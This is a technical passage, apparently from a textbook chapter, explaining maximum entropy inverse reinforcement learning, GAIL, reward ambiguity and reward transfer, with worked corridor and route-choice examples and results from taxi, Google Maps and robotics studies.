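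To find the weights, we can look for those that make the observed paths most probable. The log-probability of an observed path is θ · f(path) − log Z. The derivative of log Z is the average of f under the model, so the gradient is

observed feature counts − expected feature counts.

If drivers use the motorway more than the model predicts, the motorway's weight in the reward goes up, and if they use it less, the weight goes down. The fit stops when the drivers' average use matches the average the model predicts. When each action has only one possible outcome, the problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

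Take one motorway route and one local road, with a single weight for using the motorway. At weight 0 the model splits the trips evenly, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Adding the gradient to the weight at each step gives:

| Step | Weight | Predicted motorway share | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
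| End | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0 |

The final weight is ln 4, because the motorway has to be four times as likely as the local road. If the map had two motorway routes, the same 80 percent would give a weight of only ln 2, or 0.69, because each route would have to be twice as likely as the local road. The inferred preference for motorways therefore depends on which routes the analyst counts as options.

### The backward and forward passes

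A city has too many routes to list, since even twenty junctions with two exits each allow about a million. Ziebart and colleagues instead work through the states, once backwards from the destination and once forwards from the start.

1. Set Z = 1 at the destination.
2. For every action in every other state, multiply exp(reward of the state) by the Z of the next state. Add up the results for all actions in a state to get the Z of that state, and repeat for a large, fixed number of steps.
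3. Divide each action's share by the Z of its state. This gives the probability of the action.
4. Put a probability of 1 on the starting state.
5. Move this probability forward step by step, splitting it according to the action probabilities.
6. Add up how often the model visits each state, and multiply by the state's features to get the expected counts.

The difference between observed and expected counts then tells the program how to change the weights, and both passes start again.

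The paper's example has three roads from A to B with equal rewards. A driver leaving A can take road 3 directly to B or a street that later forks into roads 1 and 2. If all rewards are 0, the backward pass counts the routes to B, so Z is 1 at B, 2 at the fork and 3 at A. Under the model, a third of drivers take road 3 and two thirds go to the fork, where they split equally, so each road gets 1/3 of the drivers.

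### Whole paths or single actions

At A, a Boltzmann-rational driver would instead compare the best route through the fork with road 3, find them equally good, and pick each with probability 1/2. Road 3 therefore has probability 1/2, and roads 1 and 2 have 1/4 each. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a defect, because the driver weighs each option only against others at the same junction and not against everything reachable later.

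The action-by-action model can even make a worse road the most popular one. If roads 1 and 2 are each better than road 3 by 0.5, it gives 38 percent to road 3 and 31 percent to each of the others. Choosing among whole paths gives 23 percent to road 3 and 38 percent to each of the others.

The choice of model also changes the inferred reward. Suppose 60 percent of drivers take road 3 and 20 percent take each of the other two roads. If the model is fitted to whole paths, the inferred reward for road 3 is higher than for each of the others by ln(60/20) = ln 3, or about 1.10. If the model is fitted action by action, the difference is only ln(60/40) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, because road 3 is compared with the other two roads together.

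Neither model is right for every map. Roads 1 and 2 may differ by a single block, and drivers may think of them as one route. In that case, the objection about nearly identical options, which Bobu and colleagues tested, also applies to whole paths. Finding out which model predicts real drivers better requires data on the routes they choose.

### When outcomes are random

The outcome of a driver's choice can depend on chance events, such as ice on a bridge. For such cases, Ziebart and colleagues proposed an approximation in 2008 that makes the probability of a path proportional to exp(reward) times the probability of the random events along it. They assumed that chance had little effect on behaviour, and the approximation is inaccurate when the effect is large.

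Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which drivers can take a safe road to a goal worth 1 or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Without discounting, the safe path has a weight of e, or 2.72, the shortcut that reaches the goal has half that weight, and the shortcut that ends in the bad state has practically none. The approximation therefore predicts that a third of drivers will take the shortcut and that nearly all of them will reach the goal, even though the shortcut is worth −49.5 on average.

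This also distorts the inference. If a demonstrator takes the shortcut once in 100 trips, the obvious explanation is that it dislikes the bad outcome. No penalty for that outcome, however large, can bring the predicted share below a third, so fitting the data would require a different explanation.

This happens because the entropy of whole paths includes the environment's randomness, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrected this by counting only the entropy of each action given what the agent knows when it acts, which gives the softmax policy with soft Q-values described earlier. The backward passes differ only in the order of averaging and taking the log. The approximation averages Z over the possible next states, so one very good outcome can dominate, whereas the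 causal version averages log Z, which gives bad outcomes their full weight. With the causal version, the predicted share for the shortcut falls to about 1 in 10²², and fitting to a demonstrator who takes it once in 100 trips gives a believable reward of about −8 for the bad outcome. The two versions are the same when every outcome is certain.

The 2010 paper also proved that, among all models that match the averages and use only what the agent could have known, the causal one has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log-probability. The approximation has no such guarantee. In a simulation, the same researchers fitted a reward to five clumsy attempts to hover a helicopter. Judged by the original standard, the best controller for that reward always did at least as well as the attempts, and often better. A maximum-margin method, broadly similar to Ng and Russell's, did poorly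 because no reward made the clumsy flights optimal.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The 2008 study used satellite-positioning records from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Its map of the Pittsburgh area had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible turns. After removing trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to a fifth of the remaining trips, roughly 1,850, and tested it on the other 7,403. The reward had only 22 features, which described road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. To save time, they compared each trip with a limited set of reasonably good routes.

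Every method received the start and destination of a test trip and had to predict the route:

| Method | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action by action, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action by action, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum entropy did best on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant. But learning what drivers care about mattered more than the exact form of the choice model. All the softmax methods beat the fastest route by about five percentage points of distance or more, while maximum entropy beat the action-by-action model by only about one.

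The weights have no natural unit, so Ziebart and colleagues converted them into seconds by assuming that interstate traffic moves at 65 miles an hour. Each additional road segment added a penalty of 1.4 seconds on top of those for its other features, which penalises routes made of many short streets. With a prior over destinations, the same model can also predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

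### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the same ideas to a road network with 200 million states. Training the final worldwide model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, with the work spread over many machines.

Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that the gain of 16 to 24 percent is a relative increase in how often the suggested route exactly matches the one people drove. For cars worldwide, this share rose from 42.8 percent under Google's hand-tuned costs to 49.6 percent, an increase of about 16 percent. The 24 percent gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which there was no worldwide data. About half of all car trips still differed from the suggested route at some point.

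The researchers combined several fitting methods with several kinds of reward in nine test regions. The table shows the percentage of car trips matched exactly. Always suggesting the fastest route matched 40.3 percent, and the hand-tuned costs matched 42.7 percent.

| Kind of reward | Maximum margin | Action by action | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
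| Neural network | 42.4 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| A separate number for each road link | 48.5 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| Network plus separate numbers | 46.8 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

RHIP, the researchers' method, uses softmax choice over whole paths for a limited number of steps and assumes the driver takes the best route from there on. It becomes the action-by-action model with one step and maximum entropy with unlimited steps. With ten steps, it produced the best routes and trained 70 percent faster than maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that people may plan this way too, weighing many nearby options and only approximating the rest of the trip.

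The results vary far more between the rows of the table than across its last three columns. With the best kind of reward, the choice among the three softmax methods changes the result by less than half a percentage point, and for two-wheelers the action-by-action model does slightly better than maximum entropy. These data therefore don't show whether drivers choose whole paths or one turn at a time.

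Most of the improvement came from giving each link in the network its own reward, and some of those rewards have little to do with what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the fit gave it a large positive reward. In Spokane, the fit gave a large negative reward to a link that the map wrongly showed as drivable. Both rewards correct errors in the map, which is useful for suggesting routes, but they would mislead someone who read them as preferences. Such rewards also can't carry over to another city, because each applies to a single link.

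The reward carries over to new destinations because changing the destination doesn't change the reward for driving on each road. A table of driving decisions would need separate entries for every destination, and so about 200 million times as many numbers.

Maximum entropy also has a weakness on road maps, which *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* analyses. Longer routes cost more, but there are also more of them. Suppose a junction has two loops that lead back to it, each with cost c. There are 2ⁿ ways to drive n loops, each with weight exp(−cn), so the total weight grows without limit unless c is greater than ln 2, about 0.69. At or below that value, Z is infinite and the model never reaches the destination, even though every loop has a cost. The researchers saw sudden jumps in the error when costs came close to zero, and managed them with careful starting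 values and small steps. A limited planning horizon avoids the problem entirely.

### How much data the fit needs

The taxi study estimated 22 weights from fewer than 2,000 trips, and recent theory helps to explain why that can work. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the causal version with rewards that are weighted sums of d features. They proved that when the model is right and outcomes are certain, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. They also proved that no method can estimate the weights substantially faster. The mismatch between predicted and actual behaviour also falls in proportion to d/n, whereas earlier guarantees for how well the fitted model imitates the demonstrator improved only with the square root of n.

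In the motorway example, 100 trips give a typical error of about 0.25 in the weight of 1.39, and 10,000 trips give about 0.025. The theorem measures the error relative to how strongly behaviour responds to the weight, so the error in the weight itself can be larger when behaviour responds weakly. If 99 percent of drivers took the motorway, its weight would be 4.6, but the typical error after 100 trips would be about 1.0, because the estimate would depend on about one trip by the local road.

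When the features leave out something that drivers care about, more data brings the weights closer to the best fit that the features allow, but it can't remove the remaining mismatch. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when outcomes are random, matching feature counts is still a convex problem but may need more data than maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions, which is no longer convex. They leave open whether any practical algorithm can run fast and also use as little data as possible.

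Behavioural cloning can reach the same d/n rate if a formula with d features describes the policy directly. Inferring a reward reduces the data needed only when the reward is simpler than the policy, as it is for drivers with many destinations.

Rewards of unknown form need much more data. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, first estimate the demonstrator's policy and then convert it into a reward. They assume only that the soft Q-values vary smoothly with the state, which is a list of d continuous measurements. For N recorded steps, the squared error falls roughly as

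N to the power −2s/(2s + d),

where s measures the smoothness. With s = 2, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 18 times as much data when the state is a single number, 100 times as much with four numbers, and 1,000 times as much with eight. With a weighted sum of features, it takes ten times as much. Belomestny and colleagues also proved a lower limit with the same exponent, so a better algorithm can't avoid this cost without stronger assumptions about the reward.

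### The ambiguity that remains

Ziebart and colleagues point out that, in the original problem, many rewards explain the same policy and many policies produce the same feature counts. The entropy principle resolves only the ambiguity about policies, by picking out one distribution over behaviour, such as the 40–40–20 split between the three routes. The method maximises the entropy of a distribution over paths, although the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces it as a search for a distribution over reward functions. Unlike a Bayesian method, it returns a single list of weights, with no indication of which other lists would fit equally well.

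What goal those weights describe depends heavily on the features. Take the maximum causal entropy demonstrator that wants C, with β = 1, and let it start in A. Counting a visit t steps ahead as 0.9ᵗ, it spends on average 2.00 steps in A, 1.06 in B and 6.94 in C. Three analysts fit these averages with different features:

| Features | Fitted reward | Goes right from A | Goes right from B |
|---|---|---|---|
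| Time in C | 1 in C | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Time in A | −1.25 in A | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Time in each room | 1 more in C than in A or B | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Each fit matches its own features perfectly. The analyst who recorded only the time in A wrongly concludes that the demonstrator dislikes A, and can't detect the error from the match. Detecting it requires data the fit didn't use, such as how often the demonstrator turns back from B.

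Adding features helps until there is one for every action in every room. The fit then reproduces the policy exactly, but Cao and colleagues proved that one number per room remains free. Potential shaping doesn't change the predictions, so the gradient is zero in the shaping directions, and a fit that starts from a shaped reward keeps the shaping.

A tie-breaking rule can still pick one reward. Belomestny and colleagues choose the reward with the smallest average square, weighted by how often the demonstrator takes each action in the long run. They describe the result as a canonical representative of the rewards that fit, but don't claim it is the demonstrator's own. In the corridor, the demonstrator ends up staying in C, where it has no choices to make, and this rule would give C a reward of 0.

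## Imitating at scale with a discriminator

Maximum-entropy fitting solves a new planning problem each time it changes the reward. On a road map this is slow but possible, because a program can work through the junctions one by one. A robot arm's states can't be listed this way, because the angles and speeds of its joints vary continuously. Its dynamics are usually unknown too, because they depend on friction and on how a plate touches a rack. The robot can only find a good policy by practising, and it would have to practise again after every change to the reward.

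### Sampling paths instead of listing them

The difficult quantity is Z, the sum of exp(reward) over all possible paths. A program can estimate it from a sample. If it draws paths from a distribution q with known probabilities, then

Z ≈ average over the sampled paths of exp(reward(path)) ÷ q(path).

Dividing by q corrects for some paths being sampled more often than others. The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every path, but a poor choice of q makes it vary widely. Suppose there are 1,000 paths, one with a reward of 10 and the rest with 0, so that Z is about 23,000. A program that samples 100 paths uniformly will miss the good one nine times out of ten and estimate Z at 1,000. If it draws the good path once, it will estimate Z at about 221,000. Sampling paths in proportion to exp(reward) would give the exact answer from a single path, but that requires a policy already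 trained for the reward, and training one means solving the planning problem again.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, got round this by improving the reward and the policy together. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy a few times and record the paths.
2. Estimate Z from all the paths recorded so far.
3. Change the reward to make the demonstrations more probable, which raises it along the demonstrations and lowers it along the sampled paths.
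4. Change the policy slightly to collect more reward, with a bonus for entropy, and go back to step 1.

The policy only has to be good enough to produce useful samples, even if it is never optimal for the current reward. It improves as the reward does.

The reward here is a neural network that takes the robot's state as input, so nobody has to choose features. Many different rewards of this kind can fit the same demonstrations, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties to help choose among them. One favours rewards that change smoothly along a path, and the other favours rewards that keep rising during a demonstration. The second suits a task with an end point, such as putting away a plate, but would be wrong for patrolling a corridor.

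In the main test, people guided a real robot's arm through two tasks, 25 to 30 times each. One task was to place a plate gently in a rack. A hand-written reward for this task had made the robot so rough that it cracked a plate. The other task was to pour almonds into a cup. The table gives success rates. The earlier method also samples paths, but from a distribution that doesn't adapt.

| Task | Earlier sampling method | Policy trained together with the reward | New policy trained on the finished reward |
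|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The last column matters most to someone who wants to know the goal. A reward that expressed "get the almonds into the cup" should also work for training a new policy with the cup in a new place, but the learned reward usually didn't. It was accurate only near the paths the robot had tried while learning it. Finn and colleagues note that someone who only wants to imitate the behaviour can keep the policy and discard the reward.

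### The link to generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network is a pair of neural networks, best known for producing realistic images. One network, the generator, makes images. The other, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones by estimating the probability that each image is real. The generator learns to make that probability as high as possible for its own images.

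Guided cost learning also alternates between two learners, and Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that it is a generative adversarial network with a special discriminator. If the demonstrator produces a path with probability p and the policy produces it with probability q, the best possible discriminator outputs

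D(path) = p(path) ÷ (p(path) + q(path)).

Usually a network has to learn this number directly. But a program can calculate q from its own policy, and the maximum-entropy model gives a formula for p, so the discriminator can take the form

D(path) = [exp(reward(path)) ÷ Z] ÷ [exp(reward(path)) ÷ Z + q(path)].

Now only the reward and Z are left to learn. The value of Z that classifies the paths best turns out to be the sampling estimate, and with that value, training the discriminator changes the reward exactly as maximum-entropy fitting would. To see what the policy learns, take the log-odds that a path came from the demonstrator:

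log D − log(1 − D) = reward − log Z − log q.

The average of −log q over the policy's own paths is the policy's entropy, and log Z doesn't depend on the policy. A policy trained to be mistaken for the demonstrator therefore maximises reward plus entropy.

The reward can be recovered from this discriminator even when the imitation is perfect. Suppose 80 percent of drivers take the motorway, the rest take a local road, and the policy does the same. D is then 1/2 for both routes, which is all an ordinary discriminator would provide. In this one, exp(reward) ÷ Z must be 0.8 for the motorway and 0.2 for the local road, so their rewards differ by ln 4.

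### Matching occupancy measures

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why an imitator should infer a reward. They studied the policy produced by inferring a reward with the maximum causal entropy model and then training on that reward, and found a way to describe the policy without the reward.

Their description uses the occupancy measure, which says how often a policy takes each action in each state:

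ρ(s, a) = expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, counting a visit t steps ahead as γᵗ.

The earlier maximum causal entropy demonstrator, whose goal is C, starts in A with β = 1. On this count, it goes right from B 0.77 times and turns back 0.29 times. Dividing 0.77 by the total of 1.06 gives the probability of going right, 0.73, so the occupancy measure determines the policy. It also determines the policy's return under any reward, because the return is the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a).

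Ho and Ermon proved that if the reward can be any function, inferring it and then optimising it gives a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. This is feature matching with a separate feature for every action in every state, and the rewards are the multipliers that enforce the matches. An imitator can therefore try to match the occupancy measure directly.

An exact match is a bad target when the data are limited. Most states and actions in a large environment never appear in the recordings, and an exact imitator would have to avoid them all. In practice, the inference also includes a penalty on some rewards. Ho and Ermon showed that the resulting policy keeps its occupancy measure close to the demonstrator's while staying as random as possible, and that the penalty determines how closeness is measured. A penalty that allows only rewards that are weighted sums of features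 gives a version of Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning. Another penalty gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions is from their average. Apart from a constant, this divergence equals the score of the best possible discriminator between the two, so making the policy harder to distinguish from the demonstrator reduces it.

### The training loop

The resulting method, generative adversarial imitation learning or GAIL, needs recordings and a place to practise, but no model of the dynamics:

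1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator briefly to output a high D(s, a) for the demonstrator's state-action pairs and a low one for the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's actions a reward of −log(1 − D(s, a)).
4. Change the policy slightly to increase its total discounted reward, and go back to step 1.

Behavioural cloning scores each action separately. GAIL also accounts for where an action leads, because the learner receives less reward later if it ends up in states that the demonstrator rarely visits.

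In the corridor we can calculate the best possible discriminator, which outputs the demonstrator's occupancy divided by the sum of the two occupancies. The result depends on the learner:

| Room | Action | Demonstrator's occupancy | D if the learner acts at random | D if it always goes right | D if it matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A | right | 1.18 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
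| B | left | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | right | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| C | none | 6.94 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.5 |

A learner that starts at random gets a reward of 0.78 for going right from B and only 0.37 for turning back, so it learns to head for C. If it fully optimised this reward, it would go right every time and so make fewer mistakes than the demonstrator. The next discriminator would classify any agent that turns back as the demonstrator with probability 1. Small policy steps help prevent such swings, and Ho and Ermon used a training algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one step.

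### How many demonstrations it takes

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure run. The demonstrators were programs trained on each task's true reward, and each demonstration had only about 50 steps. The table shows results for the six harder tasks, with the smallest and largest numbers of demonstrations tested. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the demonstrator.

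| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 / 25 | −4 / 84 | 101 / 108 |
| Hopper | 4 / 25 | 1 / 95 | 101 / 100 |
| Walker | 4 / 25 | 0 / 24 | 73 / 102 |
| Ant | 4 / 25 | 39 / 77 | 76 / 98 |
| Humanoid | 80 / 240 | 13 / 59 | 107 / 108 |
| Reacher | 4 / 18 | 82 / 98 | −61 / 89 |

With four demonstrations, cloning was nearly useless on three of the tasks, while GAIL matched the demonstrator on two of them and came fairly close on the third. A walking robot that makes a small error soon reaches a posture that no recording contains, and a cloned policy has not learned how to recover. Cloning did better than GAIL only on Reacher, in which a small arm moves to a target, though a small entropy bonus helped GAIL somewhat there.

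GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. For the humanoid, it used as few as 4,000 recorded steps from the demonstrator but took 75 million steps of its own, about as many as the demonstrator had needed to learn from the true reward. That many steps is practical in a simulator, but a physical robot may wear out first, as *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) points out.

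### Half a million agents

Many variants followed, and it was hard to tell which changes mattered. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, put more than 50 design choices into one program and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, with 11 demonstrations for each.

Reusing experience from earlier updates greatly reduced the practice needed. Rescaling the inputs often mattered more than the choice of algorithm, though whether it helped depended on the task. Orsini and colleagues found that starting from a cloned policy hardly helped, because the untrained discriminator quickly spoiled that policy. Ho and Ermon had expected such a start to speed up learning considerably.

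Part of GAIL's success on some tasks also had little to do with imitation. Its reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive. In tasks that end when the robot falls over, a positive reward for every step encourages the robot to stay upright, even if the discriminator has learned nothing about the demonstrator. Orsini and colleagues also tried log D, which is always negative and encourages the robot to end the episode early. The positive reward did much better on these tasks, but the advantage disappeared when the program treated the end of an episode as a separate state with its own reward.

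Nearly all earlier tests had used programs as demonstrators. Orsini and colleagues added recordings of people using a simulated hand to open a door and hammer a nail, and some of the best choices changed:

| Design choice | Programs as demonstrators | People as demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) |
| Discriminator's input | states and actions | states alone |
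| Discriminator network | size matters little | smaller is better |
| Limits on overfitting | needed only in harder tasks | more important |

People sometimes pause to think, so their next action depends on more than the current state. They also decided for themselves when the task was finished, while the learner always had to continue for 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this favours −log(1 − D), because the Jensen–Shannon divergence bounds the penalty for any mismatch. Two tasks are too few to show whether this explanation is right, but they do cast doubt on rankings of methods based only on artificial demonstrators. The results also show that a discriminator can pick up features of the recordings, such as speed and pauses, that have little to do with what the person wanted.

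### Adversarial imitation in 2025 and 2026

Training is still unstable, and researchers are still looking for better ways to turn the discriminator's output into a reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model write 200 candidate formulas and kept those whose policies ended up closest to the demonstrations. If x is the log-odds that an action came from the demonstrator, the winner was

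reward = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1).

At x = −2, which is typical of nearly random behaviour, the new formula gives 0.002, whereas GAIL's gives 0.13. In the simple video game used for the search, the new formula improved the score by 12.5 percent over GAIL. It also did better on average in tasks not used in the search, although GAIL did better with two of the five methods of limiting overfitting. The search selected the formula for how well it trains a policy, which is not evidence that its output represents the demonstrator's preferences.

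In robotics, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) starts its account of imitation with cloning and attributes failures largely to gaps in the demonstrations and differences between training and use. More data doesn't always fix these problems. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) cloned a program that plays a fast tabletop game with magnetic pegs and a ball. Training on 5 million recorded steps instead of 80,000 made the clone much better at predicting the program's moves, but its results stayed just as far behind the program's.

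GAIL also played badly, drifting to the centre of the board. Sohm and colleagues then varied only the distance between peg and ball, and found that the discriminator's output rose steadily as the peg came closer, but only from 0.50 to 0.52. The signal may be weak because of the set-up, since the learner could move five times as fast as the demonstrator and the discriminator could have distinguished them by speed alone. Sohm and colleagues suggest using such tests to find out what to reward. But the demonstrator's designers had rewarded it for scoring goals, and had used closeness to the ball only as a hint, which they phased out during training. Someone who inferred the demonstrator's aim from the discriminator's output would have mistaken the hint for the aim.

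Roboticists now use discriminators for a narrower purpose, to make movements look natural. Engineers write the reward for the task themselves, and a discriminator trained on recorded motion adds a reward for style. In *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026), a robot learns to avoid a ball using 90 clips of human dodges and four discriminators, one for each direction. *FMP* (2026) notes that each new policy needs a newly trained discriminator, and that recent methods avoid this by training a model of the motion data in advance.

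### What is left at the end

A discriminator has to be retrained when the learner changes, because it measures the difference between the demonstrator and one particular learner. In the corridor table, the demonstrator is the same in both comparisons. It goes right from B and is in C more often than a random learner, which looks like a desire for C. But it also stays in A and turns back from B more often than a learner that always goes right, which looks like a desire to avoid C.

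When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is 1/2 everywhere and every action earns the same reward, −log(1/2) or 0.69, so a new learner trained on it would have no reason to leave A. An entropy bonus prevents an exact match, which leaves a trace of a reward in the discriminator, but a smaller bonus leaves a smaller trace, and Ho and Ermon used a bonus in only one of their nine tasks. Finn and colleagues conclude that the reward can't be recovered from GAIL's unrestricted discriminator, which the user discards after training. Recovering a reward requires a discriminator with more structure, as in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning.

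The user is left with a policy. Cao and colleagues' formula can turn it into rewards, but leaves one free number per state, just as it would with the demonstrator's own policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that matching occupancy measures does not constrain Q-values fitted separately. If a builder opens a door from A straight into C, the policy has no probability for using it, and the final discriminator gives no reason to prefer C.

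## Checking whether the reward holds in a new environment

When the environment changes, a reward has an advantage over a copied policy because a program can optimise it again. Using a reward inferred in one environment to choose actions in another is called transfer, and it can fail even when the reward fits the old behaviour perfectly.

Suppose the agent in the corridor moves by pressing buttons, and someone rewires the two buttons in A so that "stay" takes the agent straight to C and "right" leaves it in A. Nothing else changes. The shaped reward from earlier, which gives 0 for the usual action in each room and a penalty for the other, still gives a penalty of 0.81 for pressing "stay".

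| Button in A | Now leads to | Q-value, original reward | Q-value, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | C | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | −0.81 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.81 |
| right | A | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 |

The demonstrator presses "stay", but an apprentice trained on the shaped reward presses "right" and remains in A forever. The apprentice earns 0 under the demonstrator's reward, when it could have earned 9.

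The penalty of 0.81 came from the formula γΦ(next room) − Φ(room), calculated when "stay" still led to A. If the observer had applied the same formula and potentials to the new floor plan, "stay" would earn 0.9 × 10 − 8.1 = 0.9 and the apprentice would press the right button. Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of shaping, which is tied to the move between two states, is harmless under any dynamics as long as γ stays the same. But each button in the old corridor always led to the same room, so the observer can't tell from the demonstrator's behaviour there whether a penalty belongs to the button or to the move.

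### Why a small change can be enough

Skalse and Abate proved that this problem arises for any behavioural model that ignores how an action's reward is divided between its possible outcomes, as optimal choice and both softmax models do. If the dynamics change, even in one state, some rewards that fit the old behaviour have different optimal policies in the new environment. Whatever policy the observer saw, some of the rewards that fit it are as far apart as two rewards can be. The same holds when the discount factor changes, unless the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes.

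Even a tiny change in the environment can make the learned reward fail. Suppose the floor in A is slightly slippery, so that "right" reaches B 99 percent of the time and otherwise slides the agent back into A. The demonstrator wants C. The observer's reward also gives 1 for each step in C, but adds −10 for reaching B from A and +990 for sliding back into A. The two extra amounts cancel on average, since 0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × 990 = 0, so the reward fits the behaviour exactly. Once the floor is dry, moving right always gives −10 and leads to rewards worth only 8.1, so the apprentice stays in A. If the agent had slipped only once in 1,000 attempts, a bonus of 9,990 would have had the same effect. A smaller change needs a larger hidden reward, and behaviour on the slippery floor puts no limit on its size.

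A change in the discount factor can expose hidden rewards too. Suppose room B has a potential of 200 and the other rooms have 0. With γ = 0.9, the agent gets an extra 180 for entering B from A and loses 200 for leaving it one step later. The loss is discounted to 0.9 × 200 = 180, so the two cancel. If γ changes to 0.89 and the rewards stay the same, the discounted loss is only 178, and each visit to B adds 2. Pacing between A and B for ever is then worth 9.6, more than the 9.2 for walking to C, so the apprentice never reaches C.

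These are worst cases. If every reward had to lie between −1 and 1, drying the floor could change the expected reward for going right by at most 0.02. Skalse and Abate point out that better guarantees may be possible when the true reward is likely to be simple or sparse and the learning method prefers such rewards. A sensible prior would give little probability to a bonus of 990 that a penalty happens to cancel. The rewired corridor is more worrying, because the misleading reward there contains nothing larger than 1.71.

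### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Comparing an inferred reward with another by subtracting their numbers can be misleading. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 in C are almost equal as numbers but describe opposite goals. Shaping can also change every number in a reward without changing the agent's preferences.

Skalse and Abate use a family of measures called STARC metrics, for Standardised Reward Comparison. Their standard version has three steps:

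1. Among all the rewards that differ from the given one only by shaping and by moving reward between outcomes, find the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its size (the square root of that sum), so that units no longer matter.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. The next table compares several rewards with "1 in C" in the original corridor, using the five room-action pairs.

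| Reward | Raw distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| The shaped version | 2.14 | 0 |
| −1 in A ("dislikes A") | 1.73 | 0.29 |
| 2 in B and 1 in C | 2.83 | 0.55 |
| 1 in B ("wants B") | 1.73 | 0.88 |
| −1 in C ("avoids C") | 2.00 | 1 |

The harmless shaped version is further from the original in raw distance than the opposite goal is. "Dislikes A" and "wants B" are equally far from the original, although only "dislikes A" would lead an apprentice to C.

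STARC distances also limit how much an apprentice can lose. Suppose it switches from one policy to another because the inferred reward ranks the second at least as high. Skalse and Abate proved that its loss under the true reward is at most

U × (best possible return − worst possible return) × distance,

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. They also proved a bound in the other direction. When the distance is large, some switch that the inferred reward approves of causes a correspondingly large loss. Any other measure with both properties agrees with the STARC metrics up to constant factors. In large environments the first step is hard to do exactly, but a simpler version subtracts the value of the current state under some fixed policy and adds the discounted value of the next, and a program can estimate both.

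The distance depends on the dynamics and the discount factor, so an observer has to compute it for the environment where the reward will be used. All three rewards below perfectly fit the demonstrator's behaviour in the original corridor. The third is the first, shaped with potentials of 0 in A, 2 in B and −2 in C.

| Reward | A, stay | A, right | B, left | B, right | C | Distance from original, old corridor | Distance from original, rewired |
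|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped | −0.81 | 0 | −1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Reversed | 0 | 1.8 | −2 | −3.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |

In the rewired corridor, pressing "right" forever in A is worth 18 under the third reward, while going to C is worth only 10.8. Even an agent that starts in B goes back to A. This is the worst case in the theorem, and modest numbers are enough to produce it.

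### Watching the demonstrator in a second environment

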